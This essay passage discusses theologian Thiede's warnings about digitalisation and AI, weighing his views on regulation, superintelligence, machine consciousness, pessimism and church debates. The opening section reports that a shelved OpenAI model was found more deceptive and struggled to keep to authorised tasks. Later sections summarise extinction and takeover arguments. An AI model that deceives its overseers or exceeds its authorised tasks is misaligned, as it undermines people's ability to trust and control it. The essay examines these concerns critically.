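Thiede doubts that laws could restrain such a system. While the EU was drafting its AI Act in 2023, he wrote that AI, as a self-learning system, by nature makes itself ever more independent, and so might eventually stop following legal or ethical rules. This didn't quite describe the chatbots of that year, which did not keep training themselves after their release, but a system can break rules without continuing to learn.

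In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

Thiede was right that an AI can break rules even without a hacker or a criminal behind it, but he went too far in treating this as part of AI's nature. OpenAI's testers found the fault in one model, and the company withheld it and released a different one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the fault varies from one model to the next, engineers can work on it, although a test can reveal only the misbehaviour it provokes.

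But OpenAI was applying its own standards, which a company can relax. In the essay, Thiede asks who will enforce public rules, given that the internet is global and few people can look inside the black box. The EU has not given him much of an answer. The AI Act's strictest duties, which concern high-risk systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028. The same amendment banned apps that generate fake nude images of real people, effective December 2026. European lawmakers can evidently act on AI when they agree on the harm. They chose to delay the other rules, which is a more ordinary problem than AI that the law cannot control.

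The Catholic bishops have more faith in regulation. Kathpress' *EU-Bischofskommission* (2026) reports that the commission of EU bishops' conferences wants the Union to take a leading role in regulating AI. Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe* (2026) reports that Heiner Wilmer, chairman of the German bishops' conference, said people must always be able to follow and correct an AI's decisions, and that algorithms must not decide who gets work, education or medical treatment. If Thiede is right about the black box, perhaps no present system can fully meet the first demand, which would be a good reason to insist that algorithms not make such decisions.

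In the lecture Thiede asks whether an arms race might end in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and he refers to his discussion of it in the 2015 book. He recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Thiede says the decision still ran through a human heart. Petrov himself gave a more practical reason, that a real attack would hardly have begun with five missiles. But he had the authority to reject a machine's warning, and with an automatic system perhaps nobody would have had it.

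Thiede notes that delegates from more than 75 countries discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in August 2018 and achieved nothing. They have moved slowly since. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments there had agreed to start drafting rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. (Thiede weakens this part of the lecture by passing on a rumour that the US military is secretly building SkyNet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. He cites Pravda TV, a German conspiracy website.)

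### The warnings he borrows

In the 2023 essay, Thiede relies on the alarm of people who know AI from the inside. He cites an open letter from that March, whose signers included Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Harari, as a demand that laboratories immediately stop developing AI systems. But the letter asked only for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk is also an awkward example for Thiede, since he had registered his own AI company that same month. Thiede might reply that Musk illustrates a progress trap, in which even people who fear a technology feel they have to build it.

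Thiede also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google that spring and said it was hard to see how to stop bad people from using AI for bad things. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades and who predicted in *Time* magazine that, if someone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on earth will die.

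Thiede uses these statements as testimony and says almost nothing about the reasoning behind them. Yudkowsky argues that people don't know how to give a machine goals that include human survival, and that a sufficiently capable machine with other goals would use up what people need to live. Many researchers take the danger seriously, but few were as sure of it as he was. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent, which is frightening for a technology but far from "most likely".

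Thiede doesn't think AI rule would have to be the end of everything. He believes God's kingdom will ultimately win, even if darker powers triumph for a while, and he admits that this is a matter of faith.

### Only a simulation?

Despite this fear, Thiede denies that AI is really intelligent. He draws on a thought experiment from 1714, in which Leibniz imagines a machine that can think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Thiede takes this to show that a computer can't be conscious and that its intelligence is only simulated.

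But the same visitor could walk around inside an enlarged brain and find cells passing salts and chemicals to one another, and no perceptions. Leibniz accepted this. He concluded that perception can't belong to anything made of parts, so it must belong to a simple substance, a kind of soul. His argument gives no reason to rank brains above computers unless brains come with souls and computers don't, which Thiede has to prove. Leibniz is also an odd choice to cite against artificial reasoning. His argument was about perception, not calculation, and he designed a calculating machine and hoped that scholars would one day settle their disputes by saying "let us calculate".

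Thiede also quotes the American philosopher John Searle, who said that piling up zeros and ones does not create consciousness. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man understands nothing, and Searle held that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Critics replied that the whole system, the man and the rule book together, might understand Chinese. However, Searle attributed consciousness to the biology of the brain rather than to a soul, and he thought that an artificial object with the same causal powers as a brain could be conscious too.

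Most specialists once agreed with Thiede about machine consciousness, though not for his reasons. Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, reported that almost no researchers expected the digital computers of the time to experience themselves as existing. Opinion has since become less settled. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that existing language models were conscious below one in ten, but thought it considerably higher for systems that might follow within a decade.

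In 2019 Thiede predicted, following the neurologist Todd Feinberg, that humanity would certainly never attribute consciousness to even the most advanced computer. Four years later he complained about Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who thought an AI could have a soul. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for a 2024 paper and found that two thirds attributed at least some degree of experience to ChatGPT. These people may all be wrong, but their views still count against Thiede's prediction, because it was about what people would believe.

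Intelligence differs from consciousness. Although a simulated storm produces no rain, a simulated addition still gives the right sum. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and the proofs are valid whether or not anything in the machine understood them. Thiede can define intelligence to include a conscience and a relation to God, as he does when he calls the soul's intelligence infinitely superior. Intelligence in that sense is valuable, and computers may well lack it, but it has little to do with what they can do.

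This distinction also resolves the apparent contradiction between Thiede's claim that machines have no real intelligence and his fear of their rule. A chess program beats people without wanting to win, and a virus needs no mind to kill. If the danger comes from what a system can do, Thiede can consistently fear it and still deny that it is conscious. But then his argument about the soul is no guide to how dangerous AI is, because the soul's superiority would not protect people from a machine that controlled the power supply.

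Consciousness matters to Thiede's view of responsibility. In the lecture he says machines have no conscience, and he supposes God will not judge them, only the people who helped to make them. Even without the theology, this is a good argument for keeping a human in charge of serious decisions, because somebody has to answer for the result and a machine can't be guilty or ashamed. Other theologians share the concern. *Theologische Positionen zu Transhumanismus und KI* (2023), an overview of the German debate, lists the end of responsible agency and the end of freedom among eleven recurring themes.

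### What should set humans apart

Thiede's list of what AI lacks includes an unconscious, a heart, an awareness of its own death and a sense of eternity. Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic bishop of Essen, argues in Herder Korrespondenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Transhumanismus* (2026) that the debate needs a change of perspective, because the decisive question is not which abilities only people still have. Such lists have proved unreliable, since they once included chess. They also put at risk people who may lack the listed abilities, such as newborn babies or people with severe dementia.

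Another Catholic theologian, Schärtl (2025), argues in *Anthropologie à Dieu?* that putting humans at the centre of everything is no longer an adequate answer to AI and transhumanism. He describes humans as beings who can encounter God and therefore have a special capacity for empathy and for addressing another as "you". He does not claim that this is unique to humans.

Thiede partly agrees, because he says in the lecture that neither weakness nor sin reduces the dignity people have as God's image. Human dignity then doesn't depend on whether a computer can feel, and he could give up Leibniz's mill without weakening his case for it. He keeps it, and one result is his answer to Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, then the bishop of his regional church, who had wondered whether to baptise a robot that asked for it. Thiede says the question needs no debate, because even a machine with a self could not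 be an object of God's love. It is unclear how he knows this. According to the Psalms, God has compassion on all he has made. Thiede could answer that people made the robot, but people also take part in making children, and that doesn't exclude children from God's love.

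## How was the book received, and how does Thiede answer his critics?

*Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel* received little public criticism because few people wrote about it. No theological journal or national newspaper seems to have reviewed either edition, and oekom quotes no reviews in its press sheet for the second. A sympathetic review appeared in 2015 in Strahlentelex, a newsletter on the health risks of radiation, whose readers were probably already worried about mobile networks.

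Some of Thiede's other writings have been reviewed. Hans Schwarz (2023), a theologian at Regensburg, reviewed *Digitalisierung als Weltanschauung* ("Digitalisation as a worldview"), a 2019 work in which Thiede attacks the policy behind 5G as ideology. The review appeared in *Umwelt – Medizin – Gesellschaft*, a journal of environmental medicine for which Thiede himself had written about digitalisation in 2015 and 5G in 2019.

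Heinrike Paulus (2020) reviewed a collection of conference papers, *Gott und die digitale Revolution*, for the media ethics journal *Communicatio Socialis*. Thiede wrote one of its thirteen chapters, and she reports his view without taking sides. Kant defined enlightenment in 1784 as people's way out of an immaturity they had brought on themselves. Thiede fears that digitalisation will send them back into it, and that a "digital religion of achievement" will take away their spiritual freedom. The allusion is apt, because Kant criticised people for relying on a book to think for them, a pastor to be their conscience and a doctor to choose their diet, and people can now use a phone for all three. But Kant thought people could escape this immaturity with a little courage, whereas Thiede calls the progress trap inescapable.

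In the 2019 lecture, Thiede says that warnings like his go unheard because people have partly lost the ability to sense the danger and so no longer understand them. A simpler explanation is competition, since he had himself counted more than 60 books critical of digitalisation.

### The charge of pessimism

In the lecture, Thiede answers a charge made against critics of digitalisation in general, that they are *Kulturpessimisten* (cultural pessimists) or enemies of progress whose narrow-mindedness holds up the economy. He quotes nobody who says quite that, but he does quote Jörn Gutbier of diagnose:funk, who complains that industry and its "hired mouths" portray critics this way, and Dorothee Bär, who said she was fed up with people raising misgivings.

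The word has an ugly history in Germany. In *The Politics of Cultural Despair* (1961), the historian Fritz Stern described how writers who despised liberal, commercial, modern life helped prepare educated Germans for Nazism. It would be unfair to group Thiede with them, because he appeals to the constitution and to the equal dignity of every person, which those writers did not value.

Calling Thiede a pessimist doesn't refute him, just as calling people deluded doesn't refute their trust in technology. Thiede defends pessimism. He says that the "pessimism" of earlier thinkers was wisdom, and that much of what people feared in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries has happened. He adds that optimists now hope on principle and not just from experience.

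The oldest writer Thiede cites in support is Nietzsche, who asked in *Die fröhliche Wissenschaft* whether we really want to reduce existence to a calculating exercise for stay-at-home mathematicians. Nietzsche was objecting to a philosophy rather than making a forecast. He used the example of music, saying that someone who valued a piece only by what could be counted in it would have understood nothing of it. This is a good argument against the view that a song is nothing but data, but it gives no reason to object to recording songs.

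Nietzsche also complained, in *Menschliches, Allzumenschliches* (1878), that the speed of life was teaching people to see the world as if from a train. Thiede rightly finds this perceptive, since a walker notices more than a driver. He also credits Nietzsche with foreseeing that precaution (*Vorsorge*) would one day count as a kind of madness, but Nietzsche was writing about intellectual caution, the habit of not rushing to conclusions. Nietzsche headed the passage "Klage" (lament) and ended it by predicting that laments like his would have their day and then fall silent.

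Heidegger used the word *Gestell* for the modern habit of treating everything as stock to be ordered and used, which he thought endangered what people fundamentally are. It is hard to see what event could prove him right or wrong. The idea is also too sweeping to guide anyone, including a parliament deciding about smart meters. In a 1949 lecture, for example, Heidegger said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers.

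Bishop Hanns Lilje predicted more concretely that technology would grow into an apparatus that ruled people's lives, notably through bureaucracy. Thiede calls his words almost prophetic and applies them to privacy, social media and digital self-improvement. But Lilje also wrote that a great deal depended on whether people could recognise the demonic side of technology, overcome it and arrive at a new ethos, so he evidently thought they had a chance.

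Georg Picht warned that science was escaping both political control and its own. He was only partly right, since governments have restricted embryo research, for instance, but have struggled to keep up with AI. Such predictions are hard to judge, as Picht's most famous warning shows, which Thiede doesn't mention. In 1964 Picht announced a German "education catastrophe", in which a shortage of well-educated young people would ruin the economy. That didn't happen, but Germany had meanwhile greatly expanded its schools and universities, partly because Picht had frightened people.

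Another of Thiede's sources weakens his case. The Protestant theologian Ratz wrote in 1976 that most citizens experienced technical progress as a law of nature and hardly imagined they could influence it, though he noted the modest beginnings of citizens' initiatives. A year earlier, protesters had occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. The station was never built, and the initiatives grew into the movement that eventually led Germany to give up nuclear power.

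### Counting the warnings that failed

Thiede picks warnings that he thinks came true, and anyone's record would look good if selected that way. He even includes Karl May, the author of popular adventure novels, as someone who foresaw the hurry of modern life. A fair test would take warnings from a given period without regard to how they turned out, and also count the ones that proved wrong.

There would be plenty of past predictions to check. In 1978 *Der Spiegel* announced on its cover that the computer revolution would put people out of work. Unemployment did rise in the 1980s, but in 2024 about 46 million people in Germany were in work, more than at any time since reunification. In 1981 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich told the same magazine that the first large forests would die within five years. They didn't, but the government also forced power stations to remove sulphur from their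 smoke, so his prediction is also hard to judge.

Optimists, for their part, exaggerate how foolish past warnings were. For example, many Germans have heard of a Bavarian medical board that supposedly predicted trains would drive people mad, but nobody has ever found its report, which is probably a legend.

Thiede could have used better evidence than his philosophers. The European Environment Agency, whose first study of early warnings he cites, published a second volume in 2013. In it, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and found that only four were. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the matter, or nobody had acted on the alarm. This is a good reason to take a warning about a specific hazard seriously, even if the person giving it sounds gloomy. It is much weaker support for warnings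 about the human essence, which researchers can't check in the same way.

Thiede opens his 2023 essay by observing that gloom is spreading through society, and here he also cites living writers. The journalist Thomas Schulz thinks that technology, globalisation and progress now threaten the freedom and prosperity they made possible. The sociologist Andreas Reckwitz holds that people used to treat losses as something foreign to modern life. If gloom is that common, calling Thiede a pessimist is a weaker criticism, but the gloom is no better as evidence than the widespread optimism he had complained about four years earlier.

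### The argument with his own church

The academic journal *Theologische Rundschau* published both of Thiede's surveys of the literature, 143 pages in all, so other theologians were willing to let him judge their books, whatever they thought of his. For the 2019 survey, he read computer insiders, philosophers, journalists, doctors, economists and dystopian novelists before turning to the theologians. He found that the theologians' criticism often started from outdated questions, most of them misdirected or badly put. This complaint is surprising because the writers he chose to support his own case wrote between 1878 and 1976.

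He was also surprised that the government ignored so many critical books, almost with disdain. But he had gone looking for critical books, so the number he found doesn't show what informed people think on balance. In the sequel, *Riskante digitale Transformation* (2022), he partly corrected this by including enthusiasts. He also added work on the law of AI and books by anthroposophists, followers of Rudolf Steiner. This time he concluded that some writers on theology and religion treat the subject more or less uncritically.

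In the lecture Thiede blames *Kulturprotestantismus*, the liberal tradition that sought in the nineteenth century to reconcile Protestant faith with modern culture. The Swiss theologian Karl Barth broke with this tradition after his liberal teachers backed the Kaiser's war in 1914. Thiede says it dominates the theological faculties again and keeps people from seeing dangers of apocalyptic size, because they trust science and technology to solve every problem.

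He makes a similar complaint about the EKD. He says that its synod, or parliament, pressed in autumn 2018 for the church to adapt willingly to the digital revolution, when it should have been acting as a watchman. The image comes from Ezekiel, where God holds a watchman guilty if he sees the sword coming and doesn't blow the trumpet. This may explain why Thiede worries so little about false alarms, though people stop listening to a watchman who raises too many. He ends by turning from his own church to Pope Francis, who had called for resistance to the "technocratic paradigm".

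Much of the EKD's work was routine. It set up an office for digitalisation and a fund for digital projects, and the results included digital parish registers, apps for confirmation classes and churches that were easier to find with a search engine. But even this kind of work presents parishes with a dilemma, as the theologian Frederike van Oorschot points out in *Dimensionen digitaler Kirche*. A parish that uses a commercial platform lets the company shape how it communicates and serves the trade in data behind it, but if it stays away it cannot reach people where they already communicate. Parishes have argued about WhatsApp for this reason, and Thiede's watchman would have the same problem, since he too needs people to hear him.

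The EKD had rejected the idea of a trap before Thiede gave his lecture. Its synod declared in November 2014 that Christians could freely shape digital change and were not at its mercy. The EKD developed this view in *Freiheit digital* (2021). The memorandum is organised around the Ten Commandments, which the EKD interprets as rules for people whom God has freed from slavery. On this view, people can express the freedom God gives by developing and using digital technology, provided they use it with respect for God and one another and to make society more humane.

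This is more favourable than anything in Thiede, but it is hardly naïve. The memorandum warns that authoritarian states can track every citizen and that a lender's algorithm may discriminate. It agrees with Thiede that technology isn't neutral and that computers have no consciousness, and it objects even to saying that a machine "decides" or "learns". Written during the pandemic, it welcomes the chance to see friends on a screen, but adds that nobody can hold a dying person's hand through one. According to van Oorschot's summary, it even connects the First Commandment, against other gods, with people's sense of depending on a digital power they can't quite locate, an idea close to Thiede's "substitute religion".

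The difference in mood is clearest in the preface by Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, then chairman of the EKD's council. He admires the "ingenious simplicity" of a code made of zeros and ones because it can connect people of every language. This may remind readers of the single language at Babel in Genesis, or of Pentecost in Acts, when people from many countries each heard the apostles in their own language.

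The EKD's position is weakest on who should shape the digital change. The EKD admits that the change has no control centre, and concludes that individuals, organisations and institutions must each take their own decisions responsibly. This doesn't help much when each decision depends on everyone else's. A family may want to leave a messaging service but stay because the school, the choir and the football club all use it. Thiede's idea of a trap fits that situation better than the EKD's talk of freedom. But the trap isn't inescapable, because a common rule can change the situation, for instance by requiring messaging services to work with one another.

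In a September lecture, Bedford-Strohm (2021) proposed that the church both hold existing digital structures to account through constant criticism and, where possible, help build alternatives that meet ethical standards. Thiede wants open resistance and would probably find this too comfortable. But he also asked for an alternative when he demanded that the law guarantee a wired meter.

Wolfgang Huber, a former chairman of the EKD's council, is even more confident. In *Menschen, Götter und Maschinen* (2022), his book on the ethics of digitalisation, he rejects both the euphoria of people who expect humans to become gods and the apocalyptic fears of others. He thinks inflated language is partly to blame. In his view, a self-driving car is automated, not autonomous, and even the most powerful computer is a machine that people build and operate. Huber believes that lawmakers, companies and users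 can agree on principles for such machines, and that people must switch them off if necessary.

Thiede respects Huber enough to cite his earlier book on bioethics in defence of human dignity, but they would disagree about switching machines off. People can switch off a single machine, but they couldn't switch off networked payments or hospitals without hurting those who rely on them.
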